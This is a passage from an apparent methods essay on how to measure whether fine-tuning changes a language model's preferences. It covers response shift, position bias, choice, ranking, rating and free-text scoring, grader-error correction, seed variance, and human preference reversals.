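Campbell and Fiske's criteria work for change as well as for levels. *Analyzing true change in longitudinal multitrait-multimethod studies* (Geiser, Eid and colleagues, 2010) applied them to depression and anxiety in 906 American children, using reports from the children and their parents on three occasions. Children and parents agreed poorly about change in either condition. The statistical model separated true change from measurement error, so random error does not adequately explain the disagreement. A child's sex also predicted anxiety in the children's own reports but not in their parents', a discrepancy that a researcher using only one source would have missed.

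Such disagreements may arise because people start to answer differently, which psychologists call response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as an effect that occurs whenever change in what the researcher wants to measure does not fully explain the change in scores. By that definition, $\beta_m$ is a general response shift and $\kappa_{tm}$ is a specific one.

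The term comes from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to reduce dogmatism, though in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that participants had changed their standards for what counts as dogmatic. They proposed asking participants at the end to rate again how dogmatic they had been at the start, so that both ratings would use the same standard.

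Sprangers and Schwartz later distinguished three causes, all of which have plausible counterparts in language models:

- Recalibration is a change in the respondent's internal scale. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates their back pain as 5 out of 10, then has renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain as 3. A fine-tuned model might likewise start using more of a seven-point scale.
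- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each component of the trait matters. A model might start to rate tasks by how useful they are to the user, having previously given more weight to variety.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the question means to the respondent. A model trained on the votes of a simulated citizen assembly could come to treat "Which would you prefer?" as "Which would the public prefer?"

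The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial of antidepressants and psychotherapy with 155 patients, in which recalibration hid part of the improvement. In a study of 320 adolescents, recalibration had the opposite effect on the scores. Patients in the depression trial who had psychotherapy also showed more response shift than those who took medication, so the treatment can affect the measurement as well as the illness.

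Researchers who study language models can keep the old model and question it again at any time, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. But the old model still answers by its old standards, so this does not rule out recalibration. Health researchers sometimes ask patients to rate fixed descriptions of imaginary people before and after treatment, on the assumption that any change in those ratings reflects a change in standards. Untouched preferences can serve the same purpose for a model. But *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that patients' ratings may change for irrelevant reasons if the descriptions are outside their experience. The untouched preferences should likewise resemble the target in difficulty and subject, or the model may not rate them in the same way.

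### Three edits that look alike in the trained method

Suppose a model slightly prefers converting temperatures to writing metaphors, and three researchers try to strengthen that preference by training the model on pairwise choices. The numbers below are hypothetical shifts, measured in standard deviations.

| Edit and preference | Pairwise choice (trained) | Rating | Ranking | Free text | Costly choice |
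|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change, target | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Format-bound change, target | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stretched ratings, target | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stretched ratings, untouched | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In the real and format-bound edits, the untouched preferences stay close to zero in every method. A researcher who had only pairwise choice data would judge the format-bound edit the most successful of the three.

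One way to summarise a row is to divide the average held-out shift by the trained shift. For the real change, the four held-out methods average 0.65 and the trained shift is 1.2, so the ratio is 0.54. For the format-bound change, they average 0.30 and the trained shift is 1.4, so the ratio is 0.21.

| | Ranking included | Ranking excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Format-bound change | 0.21 | 0.07 |

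Leaving out ranking makes little difference to the ratio for the real change but cuts the ratio for the format-bound edit by two-thirds. Ranking is so similar to pairwise choice that much of the habit the training created carries over to it. Counting ranking as an independent method would therefore make the format-bound edit look more like a real change than it is.

The ratio is a useful summary of the row but cannot replace it. It has no natural pass mark, because even a complete change of preference can give a value well below 1 if the held-out methods are less sensitive. It can also hide an uneven pattern, since a large shift in ratings and none anywhere else could average to 0.50. When the trained shift is close to zero, the ratio is almost meaningless.

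The ratio of 0.23 without ranking overstates the success of the edit with stretched ratings, because ratings of the untouched preferences rose almost as much as ratings of the target. The model now uses more of the scale, so two tasks it once rated 5 and 4 now get 6 and 3. A uniform rise of one point would cancel when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other, but this stretch triples the gap. Subtracting the untouched shifts from the target shifts reduces the rating shift from 0.8 to 0.1 and the ratio to 0.03, which shows that this edit was also format-bound.

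A stretch can also hide a real change. If an edit halved a four-point gap but the model also spread its answers twice as widely across the scale, the measured gap would still be four points.

### When one change should explain every shift

If the researcher has estimates of sensitivity, there is a stricter test. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, considered a treatment that affects several measures only through one underlying trait. They proved that the effect on each measure, divided by that measure's sensitivity, must then be the same for all of them. In the notation used here, for any two methods $i$ and $j$,

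$$\frac{\Delta_{ti}}{\lambda_i}=\frac{\Delta_{tj}}{\lambda_j}=\delta_t .$$

Suppose earlier work estimated the five sensitivities at 1.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing the shifts from the real change by these sensitivities gives 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. A change of 1.0 in the preference accounts for all four held-out methods, and the remaining 0.2 in pairwise choice is specific to the trained format. A real change and a format-bound one can therefore occur together, and this seems likely in practice. The format-bound edit gives 1.40, 0.29, 1.13, 0.17 and 0.00, which no single change in the preference could produce.

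The theorem also shows why a good result from the 1959 matrix is not enough. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that measures can correlate exactly as a single trait would predict even when a treatment acts on each measure separately. When they applied their test to a well-known life-satisfaction scale and its relationship with mortality, they found strong evidence against a single underlying cause. Five methods could therefore agree very well about unedited models and still provide little evidence of what a preference edit changed.

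Estimates of sensitivity may be hard to get, and estimates based on differences between models may not apply to changes within one model. The researcher can do without them by training the model at several strengths. If the edit acts only through the preference, all the shifts should grow in proportion. A rating shift that is 60% of the choice shift after a short training run should still be about 60% of it after a long one. This version of the test would miss a response shift that also grew in proportion, so the researcher still needs the untouched preferences.

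A failed test does not identify the alternative. There may be several related preferences, for instance, or none.

### Decisive answers and strong preferences

Pairwise choice has its own version of the stretched scale, since an edit that only makes a model more decisive can seem to strengthen its preferences. A common model of choice makes the problem clear:

$$P(\text{temperatures})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}$$

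Here $d$ is how strongly the model favours temperatures and $\tau$ is how random its answers are. We can estimate only $d/\tau$ from the model's choices. If fine-tuning cuts $\tau$ to a fifth of its original value and leaves $d$ unchanged, the share of choices for temperatures rises from 60% to 88%.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, looked for this kind of confusion in nine models. They wrote 18 dilemmas with no clearly right answer and collected 40 one-letter answers to each, swapping the labels on the options for half of them. They summarised how decisively a model chose with an extremity index, the average over dilemmas of

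$$2\times|P-0.5|,$$

where $P$ is the share of answers that favour one particular option. The index is 1 for a model that always makes the same choice and 0 for one that splits evenly. A single answer per dilemma can't distinguish a firm choice from a 60% leaning, so two models that lean the same way may appear to have different values.

A low score is just as ambiguous. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials with the options in one order and in all 20 with the order reversed. It therefore chose each option exactly 50% of the time, the same average expected from a model with no preference. Won and colleagues call this position lock. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.34 when accessed through a subscription command-line client. Through the developer's ordinary API, it was locked on seven and had an extremity of 0.66.

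That matters for edits because training on A-or-B questions could plausibly teach a locked model to read the options. It might go from choosing temperatures 50% of the time to 90%, even though it had favoured temperatures all along. To catch this, the researcher should report how many items are locked in both the edited model and the control checkpoint. Some items will appear locked by chance. With 20 answers in each order, a model that picked letters at random would give the same majority letter both times on about 34% of items.

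Won and colleagues are most confident when two models fall clearly on opposite sides of 50%. They initially attributed differences on the same side to how deterministic the models were, but withdrew that label because ambivalence and position lock can produce the same numbers. The same reasoning applies to edits. Greater decisiveness can move a preference from 60% to 88%, but not from 80% to 10%. An edit that reverses a preference is therefore easier to interpret than one that strengthens it, although a reversal seen only in pairwise choices could still be specific to that format. Greater decisiveness should also push preferences the edit didn't target further from 50%, which gives researchers another way to detect it.

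### Running the test

Before training, the researcher should write down the target preference, the untouched preferences, the held-out methods and the scoring rules. If they try several versions of an edit and keep the one with the best free-text result, free text is no longer a held-out method.

The test should compare the fine-tuned model with a control checkpoint, as in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, not with the original model. Fine-tuning on short answers can make a model terse or more decisive regardless of their content, and a control given the same kind of training will show much of the same effect. Steering involves no training, so a reasonable control is the same model with a random vector of equal length added to its activations.

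*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) is a good example of how to report the result. It describes fine-tuning GPT-2, a small early language model, to strengthen or weaken its preference for particular grammatical constructions, with five seeds for each condition. Scores in the strengthening condition rose by 0.66 to 0.84, with an average of 0.73, while changes in the control condition ranged from −0.02 to 0.06. The ranges make it clear that even the smallest increase from strengthening was far larger than any change in the control.

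Most effects will be less clear. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracy scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread was larger than every difference between training recipes that they had been trying to explain. In the run with the low score, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt had asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Seeds can evidently affect how a model answers as well as what it knows. To detect a difference of $\Delta$ with 90% power at the 5% level, they estimate that each condition needs about

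$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points would take 11 seeds per condition and one of 3.2 points would take 40. Even these figures are rough, because three runs say very little about $\sigma$. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points.

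More sampling can't make up for too few seeds. With $S$ seeds per condition, $I$ items and $N$ answers to each item, the variance of the average shift is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{I}+\frac{2\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{S\,I\,N},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ describes how much the shift varies between items. Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the researcher uses 5 seeds, 50 items and 40 answers. The standard error is then about 0.14, and differences between seeds account for more than four-fifths of the variance. Doubling the number of answers would make almost no difference. Confidence intervals should therefore reflect variation between seeds and items, not treat all 10,000 answers per condition as independent. If a researcher can afford only one seed, the interval applies to that checkpoint alone.

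A shift that does not differ significantly from zero is not enough to show that an untouched preference stayed the same, since a small or noisy experiment would nearly always give that result. An equivalence test requires evidence that any shift is small. The researcher chooses in advance the largest shift that would be harmless, perhaps 0.2, and concludes that a preference is unchanged only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. With the standard error of 0.14 above, the interval would extend more than 0.2 on either side of the estimate, so an experiment with five seeds could not pass this test even if the observed shift were exactly zero. Ten seeds would be just about enough. The same standard should apply to a claim that an edit was format-bound, because that claim depends on the free text and costly choices having stayed roughly the same.

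The researcher should also report how often each checkpoint refuses to answer. Won and colleagues found that Opus refused 74 of 720 forced choices through the ordinary interface, often objecting that a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. When they added a system prompt like those coding agents use, it refused none. They also warn that an automatic scorer may extract an "A" or "B" from a hedged refusal and record a choice the model never made. Leaving refusals out can exaggerate a shift. Suppose an edited model picks temperatures in 27 of 40 trials, picks metaphors in 3 and refuses the other 10. It chose temperatures in 90% of its answers, but the share over all 40 trials could be anywhere from 68% to 93%, depending on how it would have answered the 10 it refused.

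## How choices, ratings, rankings and free text are scored

A researcher can use each of the four verbal methods to ask one model about its preferences among three tasks: writing ten metaphors, explaining a scientific concept and converting ten temperatures to Celsius. The model answers with letters for choices, ordered lists for rankings, numbers from 1 to 7 for ratings and paragraphs for free text. Each kind of answer needs its own scoring rule before the researcher can compare them. All the figures for these three tasks are hypothetical.

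### Pairwise choice

The model only has to produce one letter. Suppose that, after a correction for the order of the options, it picks metaphors over explaining in 60% of trials, explaining over temperatures in 73% and metaphors over temperatures in 80%. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option $i$ a utility $u_i$ and assumes that only the differences matter:

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

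Utilities of 0.6 for metaphors, 0.2 for explaining and −0.8 for temperatures reproduce all three percentages. The first two percentages determine both gaps between the utilities (0.4 and 1.0). The third is a small test of the model, since it could have differed from the value those gaps predict.

Thurstone's older model, the kind that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, gives each option's bell curve a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

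$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the bell curves are equally wide, the two models give almost the same spacing in different units.

The Bradley–Terry formula matches how a language model chooses between two answer tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a fixed rule turns the logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is equivalent to adding random noise of a certain shape to each logit and picking the highest total, which is how economists have modelled human choice since the 1970s. If the weights are public, a researcher can therefore read the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" without sampling any answers. But the proof covers only the step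 from logits to letters, so it doesn't show that the logit for "A" reflects how much the model favours the option labelled A. Often that logit partly reflects the option's position.

Suppose metaphors beat temperatures in 90% of trials when they are option A, but only 65% when they are option B. Buchanan and Foster correct for this with log odds, the logarithm of A's share divided by B's:

$$\Delta z=\tfrac12\left[\Delta u-\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right]$$

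$\Delta u$ is the log odds of answering A in one layout, and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ is the log odds of answering A with the options swapped. Subtracting the second from the first cancels any constant bonus for coming first, which has the same sign in both layouts, and keeps the preference, which changes sign. In the example, the log odds are 2.20 and −0.62, and half their difference gives a corrected gap of 1.41, or 80%. A plain average of the two shares would give 77.5%. Half the sum of the log odds is the bonus for coming first, here 0.79.

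The same bonus would matter much more for metaphors and explaining, which are only 0.4 apart. Metaphors would win 77% of trials when listed first and 40% when listed second, so a researcher who used only one order would report whichever task came first as the favourite.

Buchanan and Foster found this pattern in seven open-weight models. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and counted how often it picked the same slot in both layouts.

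| Portfolios | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The two have equal utility on the model's estimated scale | 42% |

The 14% comes from real trade-offs, although the main text treats the bias as harmless on the grounds that it appears only between identical portfolios. Asking for reasoning before an answer did not remove the bias, and in Llama 3.1 8B it raised the bonus for coming first from 0.17 to 2.63.

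A fair comparison of methods needs to present each pair of options in both orders and in several wordings. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 50 paraphrases of one question in both orders and found that small changes of wording could alter which features of an option helped it to win. The effect of position also varied. The order of people's names barely affected GPT-5 Mini's choices, but it picked the first of two fictional cities only 39% of the time.

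Utilities from pairwise choice have no zero, so even a well-balanced set of choices can't show whether the model likes all three tasks or none of them. Forced choice also hides indifference. When models can answer "Equal" or "Depends", *Mind the Gap* leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports their frequency separately. That seems better than counting each one as half a win, which would treat "Depends" as evidence that the model likes both options equally.

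A single scale may also fail to describe a model's preferences. Suppose a language model picks $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, each at least half the time. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models with equal noise for every option then imply that it picks $i$ over $k$ at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The three tasks meet this condition, since 80% is more than 73%. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to seven open-weight models with sets of 50 items, and in nearly every case found violations too large to be sampling noise. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

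Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several orderings, each internally consistent, and they show that a mixture of orderings often predicts its choices better than a single one. They think the orderings may reflect the different values of the many people whose writing and feedback went into training. Their evidence against a single scale is stronger than their evidence for this explanation. OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of US city populations required the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, and it's hard to see how competing values could explain that.

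### Rankings

To rank the tasks, the model has to consider all of them at once and write them in order. The Plackett–Luce model treats this as a series of choices, in which the model picks its favourite, then its favourite of what remains:

$$P(a\succ b\succ c)=\frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a}+e^{u_b}+e^{u_c}}\times\frac{e^{u_b}}{e^{u_b}+e^{u_c}}$$

Suppose the researcher collects 100 rankings and shuffles the list each time.

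| Order given | Rankings |
|---|---|
| Metaphors, explaining, temperatures | 49 |
| Explaining, metaphors, temperatures | 29 |
| Metaphors, temperatures, explaining | 11 |
| Temperatures, metaphors, explaining | 5 |
| Explaining, temperatures, metaphors | 4 |
| Temperatures, explaining, metaphors | 2 |

The best-fitting utilities are about 0.9, 0.3 and −1.2. Every gap is 1.5 times as large as in pairwise choice, so the relative spacing is the same. The gaps may be larger only because the model is less random when it writes a list, not because its preferences among the tasks are stronger.

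If the language model gave the same order all 100 times, the formula would have no finite solution, because larger gaps between the options' scores would always fit better. The researcher would know the order of the options but nothing about how far apart they are. Pairwise choice has the same problem when one option wins every trial.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested it by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk. They scored each comparison as

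$$\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the change in the log odds between the original two. A score of 1 means no change. The averages for 12 models ran from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single comparison, 0.92 would mean that the odds changed by about 17%, and 0.12 that they changed roughly fifteenfold.

The comparison between models is a little unfair to decisive ones, because the same proportional disturbance produces a larger $D$ when the gaps between a model's logits are large. Gemma 4's logits responded most strongly to differences between portfolios, and Llama 3.1 8B's responded least. Still, no model reached 1, so a task's score in a ranking probably depends on which other tasks are in the list. The researcher should give the edited model and the control checkpoint the same list.

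### Ratings

For a rating, the model sees one task and produces a number, with no rival in view. The usual score is a standardised mean:

$$z_i=\frac{\bar r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

$\bar r_i$ is the average rating of task $i$, $\bar r$ is the average across tasks and $s$ is the standard deviation of the task averages. Suppose the model's average ratings are 5.8 for metaphors, 6.0 for explaining and 4.4 for temperatures. Then $\bar r$ is 5.4 and $s$ is 0.71, so the standardised scores are 0.56, 0.84 and −1.40.

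Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question. The resulting scores measure how easily the ratings can be told apart, which is closer to what Thurstone's model estimates. But if a model answers "6" every time, the standard deviation is zero and its scores are infinite or undefined. Dividing by the spread across tasks is safer for language models, which often give the same answer each time.

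Choices have no zero point, and the middle of a rating scale is an unreliable one. A model trained to be agreeable may rate nearly everything above the middle, so a rating of 4.4 may not mean that it likes the task. The step from 4 to 5 may also differ in size from the step from 6 to 7, and two tasks that both score 7 look equal even if the model would always choose one of them. Ratings can also depend on the surrounding items. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that when people judged gambles, the set in which a gamble appeared changed the spacing of the scores. Asking for each rating in a new conversation removes most of that problem for a language model.

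### Free text

Free-text answers have no fixed options, so the researcher needs a written coding scheme to score them. The scheme defines, for example, what counts as favouring metaphors. It might count an answer that proposes to write figurative language, but not one that merely contains some. A person or a second model then applies the scheme to each answer.

Suppose a grading model reads 200 answers to "You have some free time. Describe what you would like to work on." It marks 48% as favouring metaphors or similar work, 31% as favouring explanation and 9% as favouring conversion or similar work. These shares include the grader's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a grader that accepts 30% of the answers it should reject and rejects 10% of those it should accept. That grader would mark a quality as present in 30% of answers even if none of them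 had it.

To correct the shares, the researcher has people label a sample of the answers and compares their labels with the grader's. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the proportion of true cases that the grader catches, and specificity, $q_0$, is the proportion of other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. If $p$ is the share that the grader marked, then the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, is

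$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for all three codes, the corrected shares are 51%, 31% and 5%. The correction changes the first two shares only slightly but removes almost half of the third, because false positives make up a large part of any rare category.

For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. The model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. To get confidence intervals, the researchers resampled both the papers under review and the two error rates, so the intervals allow for the small size of the labelled sample. They still had to assume that the error rates were constant across all 65,704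 pairs.

That assumption is risky in a before-and-after comparison. If the grader makes the same errors on both models' answers, the raw shift has the right sign and is only a little too small:

$$p_{\text{edited}}-p_{\text{control}}=(q_0+q_1-1)(\theta_{\text{edited}}-\theta_{\text{control}})$$

But fine-tuning may change how a model writes. Suppose the true share of answers favouring metaphors rises from 30% to 35%, but the edited model's terser style cuts the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70. A correction that uses the old sensitivity for both models gives 30% and 27%, wrongly showing a fall. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines when corrected comparisons between two models get the sign wrong in this way. The researcher can guard against this by estimating the grader's sensitivity separately for the edited model and the control checkpoint, using answers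 labelled by people who aren't told which model wrote them.

Free-text answers can be ambiguous even when they are coded accurately. A model that never mentions converting temperatures may dislike the task, or the idea may not have come up. Free text measures what a model produces without being given options, and a model may rarely name a task that it chooses in most direct comparisons.

### A common scale

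The simplest way to put all the methods on a common scale is to apply the ratings formula to each one, subtracting the method's average across the tasks from each score and dividing the result by the method's standard deviation.

| Task | Pairwise choice | Ranking | Rating | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| Explaining | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Temperatures | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −1.27 |

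Free text is scored as corrected shares. Log shares would be more like the utilities, but with 200 answers the 95% interval for the temperatures share runs from about 0% to 9%, and logarithms aren't very useful when the share might be zero.

Much of the four methods' apparent close agreement about temperatures comes from standardizing only three scores. Once three numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only one degree of freedom is left, so any method that puts temperatures well below the other two tasks will score them close to −1.4. Comparing the methods properly requires dozens of tasks.

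Standardising can also hide the effect of an edit. Suppose fine-tuning raises the average rating of temperatures from 4.4 to 5.4 and leaves the other two unchanged. If the researcher standardises the edited model's ratings by their own average and spread, the standardised rating of temperatures barely changes, from −1.40 to −1.34. With the control checkpoint's average and spread, it rises from −1.40 to 0. The researcher should therefore use the control checkpoint's average and spread for both models, as for shifts.

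Dividing by the spread makes sense if formats differ mainly in how sharply the model expresses the same preferences. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests language models as booking agents, supports that assumption. It tried four variations on six models, including JSON records and reasoning before the answer. The format changed how sharply a model chose and the dollar values inferred from its choices, but not the direction of its preferences.

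Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion, the rate at which it trades expected return for lower risk. This rate is a ratio of two effects on the logits, so a change in sharpness cancels out. Gemma 4's risk aversion was between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings they tried. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.0091 in the main wording and 0.0002 when the same portfolios appeared in a compact table. Rescaling the logits would not remove this difference, so it is a change in what the model seems to favour.

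They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on new pairs of portfolios. This was very close to the target, but both the training and the test used one-letter choices. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the preference would persist if the model deliberated at length.

### Procedure invariance and its failure in people

In the table, metaphors score higher than explaining on three methods but lower on ratings. Decision theorists traditionally assumed procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking about a preference produce the same order. If this assumption holds, the researcher should attribute the discrepancy to noise.

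Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that it fails in people. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. One pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

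In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 students (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

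Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this. They supposed that each person had one true preference but sometimes reported the wrong one, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If $p$ is the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet, $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25, but the values calculated from the three experiments were 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. So no combination of $p$ and error rates could have produced the results.

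Real money didn't remove the effect. In the third experiment, 14 students received careful individual instruction, answered everything three times and played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six of them reversed every time they chose the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes. The experimenters then interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of the reversals, if necessary by showing how someone could use their answers to keep taking their points. Two still refused to change their answers. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

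Their explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people who choose between bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more people set a higher price on the long shot (a correlation of .55), but the ratio had no effect on choices (−.03). Differences in the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

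Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a similar difference between choosing and matching. One of their problems described two road safety programmes. The first would reduce casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the second would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose took the first. In the matching task, other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% gave a figure that implied a preference for the first programme.

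People choosing between options can decide by the attribute that matters most, here casualties, whereas matching requires them to work out an exchange rate between attributes. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the result to other ways of answering. Judgments of how strongly people preferred one option gave results similar to choices, monetary values gave results similar to matching, and ratings fell in between. Some psychologists concluded that people partly construct their preferences as they answer.

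Any stable difference between methods cancels when the shift from a preference edit is calculated. A greater problem is that methods may weight the same attribute differently. An edit that increased the weight a model gives to the size of a prize could change the prices it states a lot and its choices very little. Both shifts would be accurate, and the disagreement would not mean that the edit's effect was limited to one response format.

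### The same question put to models in two ways

Economists who value goods without a market price have long compared votes with stated amounts. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, did this with language models in a study published in October. They took a survey about water quality in American rivers and asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a policy that would cost it a fixed tax every year for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000. They scored willingness to pay as the first tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes, and also fitted a curve:

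$$P(\text{yes}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the tax, and the estimated willingness to pay is $\alpha/\beta$, the tax at which the model is equally likely to vote yes or no.

The method works only if yes votes fall as the tax rises. They did for the newest models. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. But Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, including those at $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes in 87% of trials at $3,000. When the share of yes votes barely changes with the tax, $\beta$ is close to zero and $\alpha/\beta$ is meaningless.

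In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models an open question about the maximum tax the household should accept.

| Model | Yes votes at $3,000 a year | Median maximum when asked openly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | $575 to $1,650 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | $400 to $1,200 |

The household in the open question had an income of $100,000, so the two formats don't match exactly. That difference makes the result more striking, because a richer household should be willing to pay more. A tendency to say yes is a more likely explanation. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so they can't rule out that position or wording kept the votes high. The open answers were also unstable, since Haiku's were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first as when it gave only a number.

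Neither format therefore gives a dependable value for the older models. Comparing the two scoring rules would not have revealed this because, as Alexander and Kling point out, both use the same votes. The newest models never received the open question, so the study doesn't show whether their answers would have agreed across the two formats. The models were also advising someone else, and their answers may reflect what they consider good advice more than any preferences of their own.

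*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes such comparisons more exact by having a model estimate the most a user would pay for each of two items and, separately, how much the price of one would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If the first two estimates are $40 and $30, and both items cost the same, the price change should be exactly $10. All the estimates are in dollars, so researchers can measure any inconsistency directly, without converting to a common scale.

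A smaller change of format can matter too. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from twelve options. Ten were tasks that Anthropic had used to study an earlier model, five of them harmful, such as planning to sabotage nuclear power plants, and the other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models answered either in free-form text, which a third model coded, or in a structured format that forced them to pick one option. The experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers and fixed "Do nothing" at zero, which gave the scale a reference point that pairwise choice normally lacks.

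Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but the sizes of the ratings often differed, sometimes by more than sampling error could explain. Agreement on sign was a fairly easy test because the harmful tasks were so extreme. Part of the disagreement came from refusals. In free-form text, both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, while the structured format always recorded a winner. The zero point, doing nothing, wasn't entirely stable either. In the structured format, Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of two of those same tasks, so whether it seemed to prefer a task to doing nothing could depend on the amount of work involved.

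## Choices that cost the model something

A model loses nothing when it rates writing metaphors at 6 and converting temperatures at 4, and the same is true of its rankings, its free text and most of its pairwise choices. A choice can also require the model to give something up, which it probably wouldn't do merely out of a habit of answering questionnaires. Such choices are hard to design because it is hard to find something that a language model can lose.

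### What a model can give up

Researchers have tried three kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | Example | What the model gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated | A game in which the best-paid option also brings pain | Points that exist only in the prompt |
| Performed | The model has to carry out the task it picks, or take extra steps to reach it | Output, steps or time, which the researcher can count |
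| Conflict with a trained goal | To disadvantage a charity, the model would have to answer a question wrongly | Accuracy or helpfulness |

A choice can both take effect immediately and cost the model something. For instance, *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) studies models that can end a conversation. Doing so takes effect at once and means the model stops helping the user.

Economists trust choices with consequences because people who misstate their preferences end up with something they like less. For example, someone who prefers tea but asks for coffee gets coffee. A procedure is incentive-compatible if participants do best by revealing their true preferences. Wang and colleagues apply the same logic to language models, using the task itself as the stake instead of money.

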